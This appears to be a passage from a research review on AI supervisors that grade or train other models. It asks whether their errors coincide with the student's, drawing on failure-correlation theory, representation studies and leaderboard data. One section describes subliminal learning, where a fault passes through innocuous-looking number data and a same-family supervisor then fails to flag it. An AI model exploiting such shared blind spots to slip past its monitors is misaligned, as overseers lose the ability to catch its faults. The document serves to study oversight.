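Even a rising *k* does not necessarily mean that models are growing more alike. If developers eliminated every error on the easy questions but made no progress on the hard ones, the average error rate would fall to 5% and *k* would rise to 0.47, even though the models would differ on the hard questions exactly as much as before. If capable models all came to give the same answers, *θ* would be 0 or 1 on every question, so the supervisor would make all of its student's errors and *k* would be 1. A researcher has to compare models on questions of similar difficulty to tell these two explanations apart.

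Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million inputs that simulated real use. The individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Separate development therefore didn't make failures independent in this case, though difficulty may not have been the only cause, since the programmers could also have shared habits or training, as language models share data.

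Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programmers who deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are these functions, two versions fail together at this rate:

(mean of *θ*₁) × (mean of *θ*₂) + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

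A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. Suppose each method again fails half the time on 10% of inputs and 1% of the time elsewhere, but the hard inputs for one method are easy for the other. Versions built with different methods then fail together on about 0.11% of inputs, less than a third of the rate for unrelated failures. If they were a student and its supervisor, the supervisor would be wrong on less than 2% of the student's errors. Littlewood reached a similar result for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

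Even if some inputs are hard for both methods, the developer loses nothing by mixing equally reliable methods. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the outcome Eckhardt and Lee described is the worst possible. This is because the product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than same-method pairs do on average.

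It is much less certain that a developer can find methods with a negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* that design diversity clearly improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much. They also found it hard to establish how dependent the failures in a particular system are. An AI developer has the same difficulty. The developer can seek diversity by choosing a supervisor with different training data or a different architecture, but still has to find out whether the supervisor's errors fall on different questions from the student's.

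### Adding more supervisors

If several supervisors check each answer and the majority decides, random mistakes tend to cancel out, as they do in N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much this helps when some inputs are harder than others. In one of their examples, a single program fails on one input in 5,000, and no more than 10% of programmers get any given input wrong. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Allowing for coincident errors raises the number of versions needed to seventeen.

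Voting works much less well on inputs that half or more of the possible supervisors get wrong. In the earlier example, with *θ* at 0.5 on the hard questions, one supervisor is wrong on 5.9% of questions. Three supervisors would be wrong on just over 5%, and adding more could not bring the figure below 5%. If *θ* on the hard questions were 0.6 instead, three supervisors would reduce the error rate from 6.9% to 6.5%, but seven would raise it to 7.1%, and the rate for a very large panel would approach 10%. Larger panels do worse here because most supervisors are wrong on the hard questions, and a larger panel reflects the majority more reliably. Eckhardt and Lee also found cases in which adding versions beyond a certain number makes a system worse.

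A developer could avoid this by holding back an answer whenever any supervisor disagrees with it. With *θ* at 0.5 on the hard questions, one supervisor would miss a student's error on 2.5% of all questions, but all five members of a panel would miss it on only about 0.16%. The panel would also raise more false alarms, objecting to right answers on 9.2% of questions, compared with 3.4% for one supervisor. Someone would then have to decide which objections are justified, and if people could do that with little effort, the developer would have had less need for AI supervisors.

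When supervisors give scores instead of verdicts, the developer can take their average. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for this situation. Suppose that each of *N* supervisors makes errors with variance *σ*², and that the correlation between any two supervisors' errors is *ρ*. The variance of the average error is:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

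The formula follows from adding the *N* variances, each *σ*², and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each *ρσ*², and dividing by *N*². As the panel grows, the term containing *N* shrinks, but *ρσ*² remains. If *ρ* is 0.5, four supervisors reduce the variance to 62.5% of a single supervisor's, and an unlimited number reduce it to 50%, the same as two supervisors with uncorrelated errors. More generally, an unlimited panel has the same variance as 1/*ρ* supervisors with uncorrelated errors.

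Ross and colleagues estimated this floor for seven language models that acted as traders in 64 market scenarios. They measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. Averaging that part over an unlimited number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model. Some of it can have a good reason, such as limits on what a model may hold, so the figure is only a rough guide to how correlated errors are in grading. The formula also leaves out any error that is constant across answers. If every supervisor marks every essay a point too high, the average will also be a point too high, but the variance won't change.

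### Learning from a flawed supervisor

Supervisors also write training labels, and here the question is why a student would avoid errors in labels that it is trying to reproduce. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an answer in terms of misfit, which is the difference that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels after training. They prove that, under certain conditions:

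student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The supervisor's and student's errors are the average squared differences between their own answers and the truth. Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

Suppose a supervisor marks two essays that both deserve 5 out of 10. It overrates neat layout, so it gives the neat essay 9 and the other 5. The student's representation doesn't record layout, and the essays are otherwise alike, so the student has to give them the same mark. The mark that best fits the supervisor's is 7. The supervisor's average squared error is (16 + 0)/2, or 8, and the student's is 4. The student does better because it can't reproduce the supervisor's bias towards neat layout, and its improvement of 4 equals the misfit, which is the average squared difference between its marks and the supervisor's.

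Charikar and colleagues give a geometric proof that treats every possible set of answers as a point. Training moves the student to the point nearest the supervisor among those it can reach. They assume that the truth is one of these reachable points and that the points form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two reachable points is also reachable. The lines from the student's final point to the supervisor and to the truth then form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality.

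Convexity holds if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer and leaves the student's representation fixed. The exact inequality also requires training to find the best fit over all possible data. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds, with added error terms, when the student can only come close to the truth or has a limited number of labels. These terms shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows.

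If the student's representation records everything that the supervisor's does, including layout, the student can reproduce the marks 9 and 5 exactly. Misfit then falls to zero, and the student is as wrong as its supervisor. But the two models can share an error even when their representations differ. If the supervisor had given both essays 9, a student that doesn't represent layout would have copied that too. A difference in representation helps only if the supervisor's mistake depends on something the student doesn't represent.

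Misfit is also not valuable in itself, since a student that answered at random would disagree with its supervisor a great deal. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a version of the inequality that requires neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth, so it covers classifiers, which usually violate the convexity assumption. This version applies to averages over many training runs and adds a penalty to the right-hand side. For squared error, the penalty disappears if the student's answers match the average answers of all the supervisors that could have led to the same student. Misfit then indicates that the student has averaged out the quirks of its particular supervisor. A random student would have a large penalty as well as a large misfit.

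*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail how overlap determines what a student inherits. In its setup, the supervisor learns from a small set of noisy labels and then labels a larger set of examples for the student. Both models fit a linear function to fixed features, which the exact version of the result assumes are normally distributed. Both can represent the task almost perfectly, so nearly all of the supervisor's error is variance, the part that would change if it had learned from a different sample of noisy labels.

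Suppose that the supervisor relies on *w* features and the student on *q*, that *o* of them overlap, and that the student trains on *L* labels. Dividing the student's variance by the supervisor's gives:

[*o* + (*q*/*L*)(*w* − *o*)] / *w*

The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the *o* overlapping features, however many labels it is trained on. In the other *w* − *o* features, the noise is multiplied by *q*/*L*, which approaches zero as the number of labels grows. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor that identifies cars by their shape and a student that identifies them by their logo. The supervisor's mistakes about shape are mostly unrelated to logos, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many cars.

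In one set of simulations, Dong and colleagues gave the supervisor 200 features and the student 100. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives a student variance of 14.5% of the supervisor's if 10 features overlap, and 50.5% if 90 do. The simulated student did better than its supervisor in both cases, but with an overlap of 90 it did worse than an identical student trained directly on the small set of noisy labels.

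The effect of complete overlap depends on which model's features contain the other's. If the student has all of the supervisor's features, *o* equals *w*, the ratio is 1 and the student reproduces all the noise. If the supervisor has all of the student's features and many more, the student still gains, because it cannot reproduce noise in the features it lacks. With 100 of the supervisor's 200 features, its variance can fall to about half.

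This result is less reassuring about blind spots than about noise. A blind spot is systematic, so a supervisor trained on another sample of the same data would probably have it too, and it would not count as variance. Dong and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the student's systematic error, and that limit allows the student to inherit all of the supervisor's. When they made the labels less noisy in their simulations, so that variance was no longer the main source of error, the student sometimes failed to improve on its supervisor. The inequality of Charikar and colleagues covers systematic errors, such as the preference for neat layout, but only those the student can't represent.

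A student can still outperform its supervisor when both use the same features. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes a student and supervisor that share features but differ in regularization, a penalty on large weights that reduces fitting to noise. If the supervisor's penalty was too weak, the supervisor has learned some of the noise in its labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above its best value, a student with the same kind of penalty can never do better. A student may still improve on a well-tuned supervisor by penalizing some features more than others in a way that suits the task, which Moniri and Hassani suggest could result from better pretraining. Two models that use the same features can therefore make different errors, because one relies more on the features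 that matter.

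## Measurements inside networks: what converges and what stays particular to one model

The theory predicts some convergence but not how much, so researchers have to compare the activations of real networks. Huh and colleagues do this by counting the nearest neighbors that two networks share. If each input has *k* neighbors in each network, their mutual nearest-neighbor alignment is:

alignment = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbors / *k*)

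Suppose an image model receives photographs of five objects and a language model receives a caption for each. The table lists each object's two nearest neighbors in each model, so *k* is 2.

| Object | Neighbors in the image model | Neighbors in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, lime | lime, orange | 1 of 2 |
| Lime | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, orange | 1 of 2 |
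| Orange | basketball, lemon | lemon, lime | 1 of 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, lime | basketball, lemon | 1 of 2 |
| Basketball | orange, tennis ball | tennis ball, orange | 2 of 2 |

The image model groups the objects partly by color, and the language model groups them by what they are. Their alignment is 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each object has just four possible neighbors, so two unrelated networks would have half of each object's nearest neighbors in common on average. The chance level for *n* inputs is *k*/(*n* − 1). The measure also ignores the distances to the neighbors and their order. The basketball counts as a full match even though its closest neighbor differs between the two models.

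### How far alignment rises with ability

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. They tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They measured alignment between models of similar ability, using 1,000 photographs of places and the ten nearest neighbors of each. Models that solved many tasks represented the photographs in similar ways, while models that solved few varied much more.

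This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability. Of the 78 models, 49 had the same small design and differed in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Training only on synthetic images may make a model weak and also give it unusual representations.

Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations of the captions aligned with a vision model's representations of the images. The alignment score of 0.16 means that the two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbors on average. Unrelated models would share about one neighbor in a hundred, so the alignment is far above chance but far from a common representation. Training also affected alignment. CLIP, a vision model that learns from images and captions together,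 aligned with language models better than other vision models did, but lost some of this alignment after further training on image classification alone.

A low score on a small collection of images can still overstate the agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model has little choice of neighbors among 1,024 images, so two models may choose the same one because nothing closer is available. With millions of images, a vision model can match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one that mentions the same kind of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the alignment between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they let the number of neighbors grow to 1% of the collection. The two models therefore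 agreed on broad categories but not on the finer order within them. They also found that alignment rises with a language model's ability, but that this trend levels off for more recent models.

These results matter less for the usual AI supervisor, which is a language model that judges another language model. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, two models of the same modality stayed about as aligned in the larger collection as in the smaller one. Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, still comparing each item's ten nearest neighbors. The median alignment between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Alignment fell less between vision models, and barely at all between language models that differed only in the random seed of their training. Two models built the same way from the same data can thus agree even on fine distinctions, which often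 separate a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

### The dispute over correcting for chance

P1, the premise that representations converge as models become more capable, requires that measured alignment rises because the models grow more alike, not because the measure is biased toward large models. This is most doubtful for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' whole tables of similarities between inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1. CKA uses every pair of inputs, whereas the nearest-neighbor measure uses only inputs that are close together.

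Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways model size can inflate such scores. Larger models have longer vectors, and with a limited number of inputs, even unrelated networks with long vectors get a substantial CKA score. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

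To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its captions no longer belong to the other model's images, and calculate the best match again. They repeat this many times and find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is:

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between language ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of global structure also lost most of their trend. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable models converge on local neighborhoods (which inputs are close to each other), and found little evidence that the models converge on a common global structure.

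Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the correction can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends mainly on the layers in which unrelated networks look most alike, and it can rise with model size faster than the observed score does. For example, if a pair of small models scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3, and a pair of large models scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the larger pair appears less aligned. Shi and colleagues found this reversal in the first LLaMA family of language models, where the correlation between size and CKA changed from 0.68 to −0.85. In another family, Pythia, the correction made little difference. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They regard global convergence as an open question.

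Both groups found that the nearest-neighbor trend remains after the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result, but also that the trend flattens as models are required to agree more closely on the distances between neighbors. These findings support P1, but only to a limited extent, because more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors and much less on how far apart they are.

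Even this trend can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of one language-model family with vision models, leaving out this step changed the correlation between size and nearest-neighbor alignment from 0.84 to −0.92. A family contains only a few sizes, so the correlation is a rough guide, but a reversal this large shows that the trend depends at least partly on the method.

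### Alignment on problems that models fail

P2 holds that models with similar representations make similar mistakes, so testing it requires relating alignment to the correctness of individual answers. The studies above don't do this, but *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026) examines both together. Its main analysis covers 14 language models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), and two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters serve as a check on larger sizes. All of them answered 800 problems, 200 each from tests of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The researchers recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, and used CKA to compare the models.

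The researchers called a problem hard if no more than 4 of the 14 models solved it, and easy if at least 10 did. The average similarity was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones. The nearest-neighbor measure showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584), and including the two larger models changed the average similarity little (0.901 and 0.839). The difference was largest in science and almost disappeared for everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that few methods lead to a correct result in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

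Outside mathematics, these results conflict with the idea that models converge on a true picture of the world. They suggest that a supervisor and student are most alike where both fail, which may look like evidence for the argument about shared blind spots, but the researchers propose a different reason. In a language model, attention determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. In the six models they examined, attention was spread more evenly over the question when the problem was hard. They think models that don't pick out the decisive words form similar representations because these contain little that is specific to any model's way of solving the problem.

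Two models in this position need not give the same wrong answer. Pairs of models were in fact more similar on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on those where their answers matched (0.906). The results by correctness are even more relevant to supervision:

| Outcome for a pair of models | Average similarity in the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
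| Both right | 0.897 |

The models' representations were nearly as similar on problems that only one model solved as on problems both failed, and more similar than on problems both solved. When only one model was right, it could have corrected the other, so a developer could not tell from similar representations alone whether one model would catch the other's mistake.

CKA scores tend to rise as the number of inputs falls, so some of the differences between scores may come from group size. Each row of the table covers a different number of problems, and dividing a subject's 200 problems by difficulty also leaves small groups. The nearest-neighbor result is less affected, but the researchers report it only for hard and easy problems, not for the outcomes in the table.

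#### From a shared encoding to an answer

A second result is that models become much less similar between reading a question and answering it. For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They took the first layer where the probe did better than chance as the point where the model starts to decide. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. The later layers are still processing the question's last token, so the drop comes before the models write any text.

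This would weaken P2 considerably, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives an average similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

The researchers then tested whether models use the information that they share. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, and applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome, so the shared signal is weak. They also removed the directions the probe relied on from each model's activations. If the models used this information to choose their answers, many answers should have changed. Only 1.5% changed on problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that at least 10 had solved.

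The 5.5% is more informative because it covers eight models and between 60 and 100 problems for each, while the first set had only five problems. The method also assumes that a few straight directions capture the information, so a model could still be using it in a form that the removal missed. Within these limits, the result shows that researchers may be able to read something from two models' activations that has little influence on either model's answers. P2 requires information that affects the answers, because only that can make two models err together.

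The study also tested untrained networks of the same designs, which had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. By this comparison, much of the similarity comes from the design that language models share, and training makes them less alike. This is further evidence against reading a high CKA score as a sign that models have learned the same things. The researchers recommend that anyone combining several models choose them by how differently they answer, rather than by how differently they represent the questions. The same advice would apply to a developer choosing a supervisor.

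### Features that only one model has

A high overall alignment score can hide differences in particular features. Suppose two models represent the meaning of almost every sentence similarly, but only one also represents whether a quotation is accurate. Their score would be high, but the model with the extra feature could detect errors that the other misses.

To look for such features, researchers need a way to separate a layer's activations into parts that they can interpret. Individual units are often unsuitable because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

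*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a feature, and its weight *a* is how strongly that feature is present. Training makes nearly all the weights zero for any one input, so only a few features explain each vector. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One feature might respond to legal language and another to misspelled names.

A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once. It combines the activations of both models into one shared set of feature weights (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*). It then reconstructs each model's activations from these weights, using a separate dictionary of directions for each model. A feature with a strong direction in the supervisor's dictionary and almost none in the student's may be a residual feature of the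 supervisor.

#### How many features recur

Most individual neurons seem to be particular to one model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models with the same design and data but different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were active on the same inputs in every model. This fits the theorem by Yamins and Nayebi, which guarantees few matching units in a layer with much spare capacity. Huh and colleagues cite a study of vision models that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns across a range of models.

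Two models that share few neurons may still know the same things, because one could encode a fact with a single neuron and the other with a combination of fifty. Features from sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this problem, but they can depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They found such differences in three language models and with several types of autoencoder.

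This is a serious objection to any simple count of residual features. If 70% of features lack a counterpart when a researcher analyzes one model twice, finding a similar percentage of unmatched features between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

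*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests why the features vary. It compares autoencoders trained with many random seeds and finds that the recurring features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The features that don't recur individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording or spelling. But together they tend to occupy the same few dimensions of the activation space in every run, even though each autoencoder divides those dimensions differently. Two surveyors can likewise describe every point in the same field exactly, although one measures north and east and the other measures northeast and southeast.

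A comparison between two models should therefore look at whole groups of dimensions as well as individual features. A researcher could train several autoencoders on each model, and treat a feature as residual only if it recurs across the first model's autoencoders and no feature or combination of features in the second model corresponds to it. The comparison also needs a baseline, which is the number of unmatched features found when comparing a model with itself. Unmatched features would be evidence of a difference between the models only to the extent that they exceed this baseline.

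Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two kinds of match between models: translation, where a method can convert one model's activations into the other's, and concept consistency, where individual features correspond one to one. The two are equivalent under certain mathematical conditions, but they found that training a method to achieve one did not reliably achieve the other. A supervisor's feature may therefore have no single counterpart in the student even though the student encodes the same information, in which case the feature gives the supervisor no knowledge that the student lacks.

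Crosscoders can exaggerate differences between models too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model before and after chatbot training. It found that the usual penalty for using many features can make a crosscoder assign a feature to one model when both have it. Limiting the number of features differently produced fewer false differences and revealed a set of features that did seem specific to the chatbot, including some related to refusing requests.

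Differences of this kind also occur between separately developed models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, modified the crosscoder to reserve part of its dictionary for each model. They found features related to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Developers and training data can influence political positions like these, so there is less reason to expect models to converge on them than on how to group everyday objects. These features make it plausible that two supervisors from different companies would judge some political answers differently. But a difference in political slant does not show that either model would detect more of the other's factual errors.

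### Differences in text and in what models pass on

Differences between models are also visible without access to their activations. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right on 97.1% of new texts, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the difference lay in word choice, but the classifier still did well above chance when another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the texts.

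Capable models have therefore not become interchangeable, but we can infer little from this about their mistakes. Two chatbots can both say that Mercury is the hottest planet and still phrase it in recognizably different ways. The argument about shared blind spots doesn't depend on models being functionally identical.

#### Subliminal learning

A more surprising difference appears when one model trains another. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the required format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterward, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. In other experiments, harmful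 tendencies passed to students in the same way.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. For instance, number sequences from one of OpenAI's smaller models did not pass on the preference to a Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a common starting point in training. The cause therefore seems to be the models' shared starting weights rather than a hidden meaning in the numbers that any capable reader could find.

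They support this explanation with a theorem, whose main idea takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that the supervisor and student start from the same weights, and that the supervisor then acquires its preference through a small change Δ in its weights. On any set of inputs, this changes its outputs by approximately *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size *η* to imitate those outputs, with squared error as its measure of the difference, its weights change by:

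*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The inner product of this step with the supervisor's change is *η*|*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the supervisor's change, and usually moves toward it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the result no longer follows. The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

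Later work suggests that the effect is also fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it largely to a few tokens where supervisors with different preferences would have written something different. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Subliminal learning gives developers who use one model to write another's training data a reason to choose a supervisor with different starting weights. A supervisor that shares the student's starting weights could pass on a fault through data that look harmless, then fail to object to it when grading the student. A supervisor from another family would avoid this route. But supervisor and student could still acquire the same fault from similar training data, and the experiments don't test whether a supervisor with different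 starting weights detects errors better.

### Whether a residual feature changes a verdict

A residual feature can help a supervisor catch what its student misses only if the feature is relevant to the student's errors and the supervisor uses it to reach a verdict.

Either condition can fail. A feature for a rare spelling may be unique to the supervisor, but it won't help the supervisor catch arithmetic errors. The removal test in *Convergence Without Understanding* suggests that a model can also encode relevant information without acting on it. The features that autoencoders find least consistently also have the least individual effect on a model's output, so a list of unmatched features probably includes many that don't affect any judgment.

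For a direct test, researchers could remove a residual feature from the supervisor and measure how its grades change. Suppose a student gives 100 wrong answers, and its supervisor rejects 60 of them before the removal and 45 after it. If the researchers instead remove a feature of similar strength that both models share, the supervisor rejects 58. The residual feature would then account for about 13 of the errors that the supervisor catches, beyond the general damage that any removal causes. The researchers would also have to check the supervisor's verdicts on right answers, because the feature might make it reject more right and wrong answers alike, which wouldn't make it a better judge.

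None of the feature studies discussed above ran such a test. They show that models differ internally, and some show that particular features influence what a model writes, but they don't measure how many of another model's errors a feature helps to detect. Their evidence therefore neither confirms nor rules out the objection that residual features would let a supervisor catch its student's errors.

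A residual feature can also mislead a supervisor, as layout did in the example of the two essays. Whether a developer should want a supervisor with many features of its own depends on whether those features improve its judgments or cause mistakes, and comparing activations alone can't show which.

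## Error records: whether more capable models make the same mistakes

Comparing models' activations does not show which errors a supervisor would miss, so researchers have also compared the models' answers. Public leaderboards give many models the same questions, and some publish every answer, so anyone can check where two models were both wrong and whether they chose the same wrong option. If capable models have similar representations (P1), and similar representations lead to similar mistakes (P2), then models' mistakes should become more alike as the models become more capable. This pattern would not prove either premise, because it could have other causes.

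### Two studies of leaderboard answers

Goel and colleagues took the answers of their 130 language models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. They used 11,828 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects and offers up to ten options per question, and 23 multiple-choice tasks from a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

They sorted the models by accuracy into five bands of about equal size. For each model, they calculated the average CAPA with other models in the same band, leaving out those from the same developer because they often share data or descend from one another and could look alike for that reason alone. Average CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It also rose within all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and within most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where results are noisier because each task has at most 250 questions.

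Error consistency also rose, as did a version of CAPA that uses only each model's top answer, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain the trend. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend, but it is a poorer guide to errors because it doesn't correct for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether question difficulty, rather than capability, could explain the trend. They grouped the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average CAPA was about the same in every group, with a slight increase for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain much of the trend. However, they averaged over all five accuracy bands, so this check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally difficult questions.

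The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests, than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers use similar instruction datasets.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a different architecture makes a model's errors more distinctive. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention, whereas Mamba models process text through a running internal state. Falcon3's developer has released both kinds at the same size. They compared these with transformers of similar size and accuracy from two other developers (Llama and Mistral). The table gives the CAPA of each pair, with separate values for Llama and Mistral where both apply.

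| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and outside transformer | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer and outside transformer | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.17, 0.16 |

Among the base models, the two Falcon3 models were the most alike despite their different architectures. After instruction tuning, transformers from different developers were the most alike. Goel and colleagues conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors different. It may still help somewhat, since in both columns the Falcon3 Mamba model was less similar to other developers' transformers than the Falcon3 transformer was. The test included only one Mamba family, so this is weak evidence either way.

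Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and calculated how often the models gave the same wrong answer. This rate doesn't depend on how often both models are wrong, so it is separate from error overlap.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
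| HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than random picks would, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairs. They defined an error as the difference between a model's rating and a person's. These errors were also strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies.

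A regression estimates how strongly each factor is associated with agreement on wrong answers, holding the others fixed. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, it predicts the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%, while sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, less than sharing a company (7 points) or a base architecture (8 points). In both records, more accurate models therefore agree more often when both are wrong, but accuracy isn't always the most important factor.

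The two studies are not fully independent, because Kim and colleagues' larger dataset comes from the same leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used. HELM is a better second test because it has different questions and includes many proprietary models.

### Frontier models and other tasks

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models have since become much more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two replies. On average, the judges were right on 89% of pairs. The errors of judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges, which all come from Google. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. The correlation between frontier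 judges barely changed after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the open-weight judges found each pair. The researchers think similarly capable frontier judges probably share errors, but they did not identify the cause.

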